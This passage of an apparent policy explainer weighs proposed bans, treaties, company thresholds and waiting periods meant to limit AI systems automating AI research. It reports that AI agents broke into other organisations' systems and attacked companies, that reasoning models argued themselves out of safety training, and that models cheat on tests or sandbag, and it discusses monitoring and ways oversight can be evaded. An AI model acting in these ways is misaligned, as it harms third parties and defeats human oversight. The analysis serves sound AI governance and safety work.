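- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A treaty proposed by a nonprofit would create an international agency, the ISIA, to class each research activity as either Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and make it available to the agency for review. They would have to prevent Banned research by anyone in their territory, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The treaty's article on this research sets no end date and leaves punishments to each government. It lists no exemptions, although the agency could change the boundaries of these categories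 if researchers or governments asked.

Article VIII would stop most research into better AI, whether people or machines did it, and so would stop automated AI research too. It is this broad because compute limits are weak on their own. Better algorithms could bring a dangerous model under the limit, so a government that wants the limit to last has to restrict the algorithms too.

The categories that go beyond today's methods have a similar purpose, since a treaty written only for today's models could miss whatever replaces them. In a note to the article, the drafters point out that AlphaGo, a leading AI system in 2016, does not fit neatly into the current sequence of pretraining, further training and use.

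### What each design catches and misses

The table applies a pure version of each ban to five invented cases. The research ban uses the strictest possible reading of Article VIII, which puts all improvements to frontier methods in the Banned class.

| Case | AI may not improve AI | No superintelligence | No training above 10^25 operations | No research into better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents find a better training algorithm in small experiments | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
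| People find the same algorithm without AI help | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| People train a far larger model with known methods | Allowed | Forbidden only if it surpasses people | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A hospital group trains a very large model on medical images with known methods | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| AI agents invent new methods and build a superhuman system with 5 × 10^24 operations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

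The process ban acts directly on the feedback loop, whatever the size of the model, and before a dangerous model exists. But it would not stop people from advancing AI without AI help. They brought it to its present level largely by themselves and could continue more slowly. If AI help makes research 1.7 times as fast, four years of research without it would produce about as much progress as two years and four months with it.

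A superintelligence ban has no such gap, because it applies regardless of who built the system or how. But it may take effect too late, because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, when the forbidden system is already running on the company's own computers. Sanders and Casar try to solve this with the list of precursors, which lets the government step in earlier.

Their bill combines three of the four designs and would forbid something in every case except the second, where people find a better algorithm without AI help. Article VIII covers that case but has a much greater downside, since it would also restrict a professor who found a cheaper way to run a chatbot.

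### The sponsors' case

Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar adds that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a strong point against self-regulation. A ban on all companies would also remove their fear of losing ground to a less careful rival, at least within one country.

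Sanders' office also lists the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. These are good evidence that developers don't fully control their agents. They are weaker evidence about automated research in particular, since most happened during tests of hacking skills, and a pure process ban would not have prevented those tests.

The office overstated its case on 3 September when it said that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its promises to pause. OpenAI had already halted reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks that summer, though nobody outside the company could have made it stop for longer.

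Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The bill could close their employers, so they are unlikely to be supporting it to promote those companies. It is unclear from a few signatures whether most of their colleagues agree.

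Khanna's argument is about when to act. He told NBC that self-improving AI is beyond today's capability but that "we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it". There is sense in this, because companies would give up little by accepting a ban on full RSI now, but once they had built their businesses around it, they would have far more to lose and more money to lobby with.

But Khanna's claim that the technology does not exist fits poorly with the bill he supports. Sanders and Casar wrote in their press release that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both claims can be true only if Khanna means something different by automation. The bill would ban products that millions of people use if Sanders and Casar are right, but almost nothing yet if Khanna is right.

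### Overbreadth and lost benefits

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. This objection is not decisive on its own, since governments also forbid people to keep explosives at home. The magazine's more specific complaint is harder to answer. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the ban on automating research has no such qualifier, so the bill might outlaw a model that automates even one small part of it.

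The word "greatly" is also hard to apply. METR estimates about a doubling for Anthropic, with a wide margin of error. If a court decided that "greatly" meant at least double, nobody could tell with confidence whether the company's managers had committed a crime. They could still face up to 20 years in prison, because recklessness is enough for a conviction.

In the press release, Casar described a narrower target, saying the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The phrase "instead of humans" would exclude most current work, which people and agents do together, but the clause that Reason quotes has no such limit. Adding one would answer much of the complaint, and a skinny bill would be the obvious place to do so. The change would also leave Anthropic's present speed-up legal, which Casar may not want.

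The bill also restricts what an AI system can do rather than how people use it, which affects people who have no interest in AI research. A bank would lose the agent that debugs its software if the same agent could debug a training job. If a law instead forbade developers to use such agents in their own research, the bank could keep its agent and the developer could continue to earn money from it. But the government would then have to find out how people inside a private company were using a legal tool.

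Casar says he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. The pause would delay any that depend on a better general model by roughly as long as it lasted, though researchers could keep using models already on sale if the precursor ban left them legal. The pause might also block some safety work. According to The Standard, it would bar anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, and fine-tuning is a common way to fix a dangerous fault in a released model. A short exception for repairs would solve this if the department could tell a repair from an upgrade.

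Article VIII also raises a free speech problem in the United States, because it would stop people from teaching and publishing. The drafters cite atomic research as a precedent. Under American law, some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. The comparison with AI is also strained, because relatively few people needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, while thousands of students learn how to train neural networks.

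Republican leaders object mainly that the United States could fall behind China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that lawmakers must "not smother American innovation" and warned of losing the race to China. President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, and his administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models. To address this, Sanders and Casar include international agreements and export controls in their bill, but the American pause would begin whether or not China had accepted an agreement. Casar acknowledges that some critics, including people in the technology industry, want an international agreement first.

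Some groups worried about superintelligence also have reservations about the proposal from Sanders and Casar. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two deserve credit for taking the issue seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has support from both parties. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have NIST, the federal standards agency, track AI's progress in improving AI but would not prohibit anything.

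### Power in the hands of the regulator

Sanders says the country can't let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", and his bill would give much of that power to one cabinet secretary. The secretary's department could decide who develops advanced models, change the compute limit every year, and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a system. The agency Khanna proposes would have similar control over licences.

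A hostile or careless president could misuse this arrangement. Because the pause has no fixed end, a president who wanted to stop AI could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts in the department empty. One who wanted to speed AI up could fill the posts with friends of the industry and approve weak rules within months. A president could also favour one developer over another, which would concentrate power in the way some researchers fear automated research itself will.

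Governments already license nuclear plants and new drugs, and courts and legislatures keep the agencies that issue those licences in check with some success. The stakes would be higher for AI if the sponsors are right about what it can become, because whoever controlled the licences would control access to it. A statute could reduce this danger by setting a fixed end date for the pause, requiring a vote in Congress before any extension, and giving companies a right of appeal.

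MIRI's treaty would give comparable power to an international office. Its Research Controls division could reinterpret and modify the categories of forbidden research as conditions changed. Some flexibility is unavoidable because nobody can list algorithms that haven't been invented yet. But a scientist could start a project legally and have unelected officials ban it halfway through.

### Defining a system nobody has built

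A ban on superintelligence needs a test for something that does not yet exist. Sanders and Casar define it as AI that exceeds people "across most domains", so the result depends on what counts as a domain. For example, a test might cover 20 fields, including mathematics and coding. A model that beats people in those two and eight others would not exceed them in most fields. If the test instead split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same model would lead in 12 of 22 fields and be illegal.

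The other part of the definition, AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, is closer to what people fear but much harder to test, because nobody can safely let a system try. Evaluators would have to infer this capability from others, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. The result would also depend on the world outside the model, since a system that could seize control of badly defended networks might fail against better defended ones. A prohibited model could therefore become legal again if network security improved.

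Lawmakers could leave such questions to experts, as they do with the safety of medicines. Drug regulators can observe patients, however, while a regulator of superintelligence would have to decide before anyone had seen a superintelligent system. The ban could come too late if the regulator waited for clear proof, but acting on the first plausible signs would stop many systems that would never have been dangerous.

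## Telling ordinary coding help from automated AI research

A law that restricted what developers do with AI, rather than the AI itself, would let a bank keep the agent that debugs its software, but it would need a way to decide which uses count as automated AI research. This is hard because programs have helped to make better programs for decades. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues gave the example of compiler optimisation. Nobody wants to ban compilers, which turn code into instructions for a chip, but a better compiler makes AI faster to train.

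A rule could draw the line by task, autonomy, effect, actor and scale, purpose, or model.

### How each test would work

A task test sorts work by type. Epoch AI's six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) are an obvious starting list. A regulator could let agents build and run things but reserve deciding, designing and analysing for people. Developers would have to label what their agents do, which is feasible because OpenAI has already sorted its researchers' agent use this way. In January 2026 most of that use was for research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. A rule that reserved only high-level planning for people would therefore have restricted very little of OpenAI's agent use.

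An autonomy test classifies work by who sets the goal, who works out the method and how long the agent works without help. Anthropic compares these levels of autonomy to seniority. A new employee is told to fix an export button, a more experienced one has to find out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now work out the method but is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

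The length of a job is better measured by the time a skilled person would need than by the agent's running time. Running time is easy to log but misleading, because the agent that repaired Anthropic's crashed training jobs took two hours to do work that normally takes a person two to three days. However, somebody has to estimate how long a skilled person would need.

OpenAI publicly draws the line at full autonomy. One aim of its September 2026 post, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is to find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". In the same post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI rejects fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI also says that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening today, so its position doesn't restrict any of its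 current work.

An effect test measures how much faster progress has become, regardless of how the work gets done. Restrictions begin when the pace passes some multiple of an earlier rate. This measure is close to what people fear, but it describes a whole company over many months, so it can't classify a single job. *Article VIII* of MIRI's draft treaty applies the idea to single projects by restricting improvements to frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency. Researchers would then have to predict their results before starting a project.

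A test by actor and scale covers only developers with enough compute to train frontier models. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge what someone is trying to achieve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposed international standards have this scope and apply to companies and models at the frontier. OpenAI says it does not want the standards to become a licensing system.

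A purpose test restricts work meant to make models more capable and leaves safety research alone. OpenAI set similar priorities in August, when it had to move paused work into more secure research environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A model test restricts only the newest or most capable models. OpenAI also used one when it required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. From 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

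"Newest" is a poor legal term, because a developer could keep making small updates to an old model. A regulator would need a common measure of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Missing those gains is a serious weakness, because much recent progress has come from reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

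### Seven hard cases

The table applies each test by itself to seven cases, using these versions:

- Task: AI may not decide, design or analyse in AI research.
- Autonomy: an agent may not work out the method for a job that would take a skilled person more than a working day.
- Effect: no AI help with research at a developer whose progress has at least doubled in speed.
- Actor and scale: no AI help with research at any developer able to train a frontier model.
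- Purpose: no AI help in making models more capable.
- Model: no use of a developer's newest frontier model.

The first case involves a business customer and the sixth involves an ordinary user, both using older models. The other five take place at a leading developer that has doubled its speed and runs its agents on its newest model.

| Case | Task | Autonomy | Effect | Actor and scale | Purpose | Model |
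|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's agent fixes a bug in a web application | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| An agent speeds up low-level training code | Free | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted |
| An agent debugs a crashed training run | Free | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted |
| A model writes training data by a fixed recipe | Free | Free | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted |
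| A program searches for the best hyperparameters | Restricted | Free | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Free |
| An ordinary user has an agent train a small language model | Restricted | Unclear | Free | Free | Restricted | Free |
| Agents carry out a safety research project | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Restricted |

None of the six tests would restrict the web application job as described, but two of them would if the details changed. The autonomy test would restrict it if it were a three-day rewrite, and the model test would if the customer were using a newly released flagship model. A rule based on either test therefore has to be limited to AI research in some other way.

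The task test fails most clearly on low-level training code. Epoch AI's list counts writing it as ordinary building work, yet few jobs speed up AI research more directly, because faster training code gets more experiments out of the same chips. With each model release, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times, according to the company. Gains on production code are presumably much smaller, since engineers have already spent years optimising it.

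The crashed training run is harder to judge. The agent contributed no new research idea, and most people would call the work a repair, but the agent worked out the whole method itself. People who mainly want to slow AI down would restrict this kind of work, but those who worry about people losing track of the research might not, because an engineer can read about a faulty setting and understand the fix in a few minutes.

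The task and autonomy tests both miss model-written training data. A model may write millions of practice problems with worked answers, but it does so by following a recipe that people wrote, without choosing anything itself. Yet its successor learns directly from this text, so the text is one of the easiest ways for a flaw to pass from one model to the next.

Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the network. A search program trains many small models with different settings and keeps the settings that work best. The task test would restrict such a program because it chooses the next trial and compares the results, even though engineers were using these programs long before coding agents existed. The autonomy test would not restrict it, because people have fixed both the goal and the method.

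Whether an automated search is a coding tool or AI research depends on how much it covers. A search over five settings is a tool, while one over every design choice is most of a research programme, and there is no natural dividing point between them. A professor told Field and colleagues that he expected automated research to look like "a humongous search" over every decision that affects a model, during training or afterwards. He saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way.

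The sixth case is Conitzer's experiment with a commercial AI. The AI made the design choices as well as doing the work, so the task test restricts the experiment. The purpose test does too, since he asked for a better model. The result of the autonomy test is unclear, because a skilled person might need a few hours with borrowed code or several days without it.

None of this made the experiment dangerous, because an ordinary user has neither a developer's computing power nor its latest internal model. But Conitzer points out that scale matters so much that an AI with a company's resources might need only a few key algorithmic improvements to train a model more capable than itself. A prompt that is harmless on a user's account could start full RSI inside a frontier developer. Tests can distinguish the two cases only if they take account of who is asking or which model they are using.

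Effect and scale give the same answers in the table because neither distinguishes between jobs inside a company. The only difference is that a limit based on scale applies from the start, while one based on effect applies once the measured effect crosses the threshold.

The purpose test is unclear in four of the seven cases. Training code, cluster repairs and good settings help with whatever model the developer trains next, so they could honestly describe the same repair as either safety work or capability work.

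### The thresholds that developers have set themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks three of them: biological and chemical skills, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has said since August 2026 that it will revise the policy.

A model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls. The entry for self-improvement lists no other safeguard at this level. For cybersecurity, by contrast, the High level also requires safeguards against misuse, and against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. (A separate provision calls for a report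 on misalignment safeguards if a model with any High capability can also carry out long sequences of harmful actions by itself.)

OpenAI uses "Critical" to mean fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet the definition. One is an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The other is an improvement as large as the step from its model o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (four weeks, for instance), with that pace sustained for several months. If either sign appears, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

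*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both signs come too late. If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace would produce two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before the threshold applied. The essay's own figure is roughly three years. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement or the test for a superhuman research scientist, and that the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and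 find that the overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

Anthropic sets its line at a doubling of the pace, which falls in the middle of METR's wide range of estimates for the company, so an outsider can't tell with any confidence whether Anthropic has crossed it. A fivefold line would be much easier to check. With present measurements, a developer probably can't set a line that gives early warning and that an outsider can also confirm with some confidence.

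The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. Since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a doubling no longer commits it to stop. The company must assess the risk, but it then decides for itself what to do.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for effect and another for autonomy. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Both thresholds call for tighter security, and the company extended its review of safeguards to large-scale internal use for advanced research capabilities. The word "substantially" is about as open to interpretation as "greatly" in the bill from Sanders and Casar.

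OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity gives some idea of what a Critical rating would lead to. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The threshold's published wording was not enough to settle the disagreement.

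On 1 September OpenAI rated a different model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. Under its policy, a Critical rating for either cybersecurity or self-improvement means halting development until the safeguards are specified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company slowed some training, tightened its controls and then went ahead, with stronger safeguards for the release. A Critical rating for self-improvement would probably also be a condition to meet before continuing. That is sensible if the safeguards are good enough, but the company that wants to continue also writes the standard and decides whether it has met it.

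The companies also publish more detailed measures of automation. In August, Anthropic counted Claude as at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's research work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level on these measures would lead it to limit anything.

### Should safety research be exempt?

The case for exempting safety research is that a general limit would slow it too. The loss could be large. In Anthropic's trial on weak supervisors, agents did far better than two human researchers, at a computing cost of about $22.50 per hour of agent work. If agents could do the same for many safety problems while people did capability research more slowly, safety research might catch up.

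Those agents, however, were working towards a rubric that people had written. Conitzer notes that in the past two years leading models have shown several new safety failures that he isn't sure anybody clearly anticipated. One is a tendency of reasoning models to argue themselves out of their safety training. A rubric written two years ago would presumably have left this out, so agents working towards that rubric would have had no reason to look for it.

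Conitzer also thinks that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. People's last alignment work would be to build the system that takes over the rest, and he doubts that they can do this well without a clear picture of what might go wrong. He cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, and calls relying on such a system a "Hail Mary". Still, he considers it better than nothing if somebody starts RSI anyway, and he favours getting some help from capable AI.

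His argument is strong against handing the whole job to AI, but much weaker against agents that run safety experiments for people who choose the questions and judge the answers. It is therefore a reason to limit an exemption, but not to refuse one.

A bigger problem for the rule is that the same methods can serve both safety and AI development. A method that lets a weak model supervise a stronger one is useful for control, but it also helps developers train better models when good human answers are scarce. OpenAI lists better reward models, which score a model's attempts during training, among its alignment techniques, but more accurate scoring can also make training more effective in general. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to the company's code. It estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. These reviews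 make the code safer and also let the company merge more of it.

A developer with an unlimited exemption could build an almost complete automated research loop and practise using it on safety problems, then switch it to capability research on the day the limit ended. The agents, the tools and the staff's experience would carry over.

An exemption could depend on what the research produces. Agents could build monitoring systems, tests for dangerous behaviour and fixes for known faults, but new training methods would count as capability research even if they were intended to improve safety. This would delay some of the most valuable alignment work, which often consists of new training methods. Developers could also be required to publish whatever they do under the exemption. Few companies would then disguise their best capability research as safety work, because their rivals could read it.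 But publication would also spread any dual-use results, so a regulator would need the power to withhold some papers.

### The objection to red lines

Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The interviewees were divided, and even supporters saw difficulties. A forecasting researcher described the main one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A red line such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry, but nobody can measure it. A score on a named benchmark is measurable, but it could misclassify both harmless and dangerous models.

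The LessWrong essay, for example, proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. The essay sets the limit at two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. But a model could reach two months by completing long software projects and still have poor research ideas. Research could also accelerate sharply if thousands of agents did one-day jobs, even if no model came near the two-month limit.

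Testing whether an AI can do two-month tasks is also hard in practice. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months is about 340 working hours, more than 20 times as long.

The interviewees also worried about when to draw a line. One said that drawing it too early would handicap useful work and drawing it too late would be useless. A researcher at a frontier company thought that AI might pass a line such as automated research without much happening, which would make the line look "pretty silly". Others doubted that anyone could enforce such limits without intrusive surveillance. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and often said so before the interviewer raised the idea.

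The objection about drift is valid, because any measurable line only approximates the risk, and companies will learn to stay just on the permitted side of it. But vague lines cause problems too, as the argument over OpenAI's cyber threshold showed. When the wording is loose, the developer interprets it, usually when a strict reading would harm its interests. One former frontier-company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That kind of supervisor has strong advantages over letting a company judge its own compliance.

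Transparency requirements avoid the drift because they don't need a line between coding help and automated research, but on their own they don't slow anything down. Governments already know from Anthropic's own index that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research, and no law requires a response. It still makes sense to require reporting first, because nobody can choose a good threshold without several years of comparable figures.

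A precise line may work best as a trigger for an outside review, with restrictions depending on what the reviewers find. A poorly chosen line would then cause an unnecessary review, which is much less disruptive than an unnecessary halt. However, the reviewers would need authority to impose limits, or the line would again be only a reporting requirement.

### Which combination errs least

On paper, the best pair is scale and model, which means restricting how frontier developers use their newest models in their research. In the table, this covers the training code, the training data and the safety project, but not the customer, the ordinary user or the hyperparameter search. The only questionable result is for the crashed training run. The rule is also fairly simple to apply, because the developer has records of which model did the work.

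The weakness is that the developer can make every case in the table legal by switching to its second-newest model. When OpenAI restricted Astra, its researchers found other uses for most of the affected chips within a week. If the older model is nearly as good at research, the rule achieves little, so this pair works better as a temporary limit while people examine a new model than as a permanent one.

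Combining the scale and autonomy tests works whichever model the agents use. Frontier developers could still use coding help of every kind, but agents could not take over jobs longer than a working day. The pair gives the same answers as scale with model, except that it misses training data written to a fixed recipe, which lawmakers could add by name. They could also use the effect test to decide how strict the limit should be, for example by shortening the permitted job from a day to half a day when an outside evaluator finds that progress has doubled. Of the combinations of these six tests, this one seems to err least. It leaves ordinary programmers alone, covers the work in which people are most likely to lose track of what the agents are doing, and doesn't require anyone to judge a researcher's motives.

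Limiting only the research that AI leads has several drawbacks. The most obvious is that it leaves assisted work alone, and METR found that most of Anthropic's speed-up came from assisted work. As a rough guide, suppose that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, measured by the working time it would take people without AI, and that the total uplift is 1.7. If a rule turned all of the led work back into assisted work, the uplift would fall the most, to about 1.26, if Claude now does its 26% instantly. It would hardly fall at all if the led work now goes only slightly faster than the rest. A government that wants to slow AI down a great deal would need a stronger rule.

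A developer could also cut a week's work into seven-hour pieces and have somebody press "approve" between them. People at OpenAI already step in during many of the longer agent tasks, so the approvals would look normal in the logs. Even when AI "leads" on Epoch AI's scale, a person approves the result, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that this person doesn't have to understand it.

Their own proposal, comprehension audits, would make such approvals harder to fake. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings any better than the field can. If they fail, work on that piece and any release that depends on it stop until they fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The audits would not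 slow down a fast team that understood its own work. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on whether one fears the speed or the loss of understanding. The audits would also take up the time of a company's best researchers, though auditors would examine only a sample of the research.

Like any compute limit, the limit on scale would have to fall as algorithms improve. A lower limit would cover universities and small companies that have no staff to estimate how long each job would have taken a person. A one-day limit on autonomy will also become outdated, because a skilled person's day of work will probably be a smaller share of what agents can do next year than it is today.

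## Waiting periods and other limits short of a ban

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would bar anyone from using a new, significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones during a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Under both versions, developers could still use their older models for AI research.

### From testing to a speed limit

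Amodei's proposals became stricter over about six months. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that independent testers examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block a model's deployment if the risk was unacceptable. He thought it too early for anything more aggressive.

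By September, Amodei wanted the whole field to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

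Amodei also explains in the essay why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models at the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. Current models do show it, so researchers can study it. Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

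His November essay turns this into an outline for American legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safety had not kept up with their capability. It would also impose the waiting period as a speed limit to prevent full RSI.

### What stops during the wait

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passages. The legal waiting period would bar using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic's version forbids research aimed at making future models more capable for the first 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier.

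Suppose Anthropic finishes a new Claude today. For two weeks, its researchers may not use the new model to write training code for the next Claude or design experiments to improve it. They may use the previous Claude for both. They may also use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work, which Anthropic exempts. People can continue their own research during the wait, and training runs already under way don't have to stop.

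A waiting period avoids much of the trouble of defining automated research. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from making chip operations more efficient to a model building its successor without human understanding, and a waiting period doesn't require anyone to place each job on that spectrum. But somebody still has to separate safety work from capability work, and many training methods serve both. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it.

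A "qualified agency" could lengthen the legal wait "substantially". The passage gives no upper limit, so an agency could in principle extend the wait until it amounted to a ban on using new models for research. Anthropic sets the length of its own wait, which Amodei says may increase over time, according to The Straits Times.

The interval is for studying the new model before it helps to build another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses that he has proposed for the time gained by slowing down:

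- operations: fixing weaknesses in monitoring, in the isolated workspaces where agents run, and in training environments;
- alignment: keeping models safe as they become more capable;
- interpretability: finding out what happens inside a model and why it behaves unexpectedly;
- testing: building evaluations that a capable model cannot evade.

The definition of the wait requires none of these. A company could comply by leaving the new model alone for 60 days and learning nothing, unless the rules on testing and risk assessment required more. Two weeks could be enough to notice that a model cheats on its practice tasks, which would be useful to know before that model writes the next one's scoring programs, but it is too short for most alignment or interpretability research.

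### How much time a wait gains

Dewi Gould and J Bostock tested waits of 60 and 14 days in December 2026 with the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by about 37. Each delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new AI model.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the delays aren't longer still. Suppose research goes 1.25 times as fast with a new model as with the old one. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model get through as much work as they would have done in 48 days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them 12 days, not 60. In general, a wait of W days costs

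W · (1 − 1/g) days per model,

where g is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old.

| Research speed with the new model (old model = 1) | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.25 | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
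| 4 | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

The time lost adds up from one model to the next. Ten models that each make research 1.25 times as fast would make it about nine times as fast in total, and ten 60-day waits would delay research by 120 days. If the same improvement arrives in many small steps, the total delay approaches W · ln(R), where W is the length of each wait, R is the overall increase in research speed and ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold increase, the total is about 138 days with a 60-day wait and 32 days with a 14-day wait.

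Those totals are close to Gould and Bostock's results, but partly by luck, since the formula leaves out many parts of the takeoff model. The formula is more useful for showing how slowly the total delay grows as research speeds up. Even if research became a hundred times as fast, the total would be only 4.6 times the length of the wait. A longer wait also adds less delay per day of waiting, because slower progress leaves a smaller gap between the newest model and the one researchers are allowed to use. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay with a 14-day wait and 2.1 with a 60-day wait.

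Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the delays are about two and four weeks. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain. (By the same modelling, Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.)

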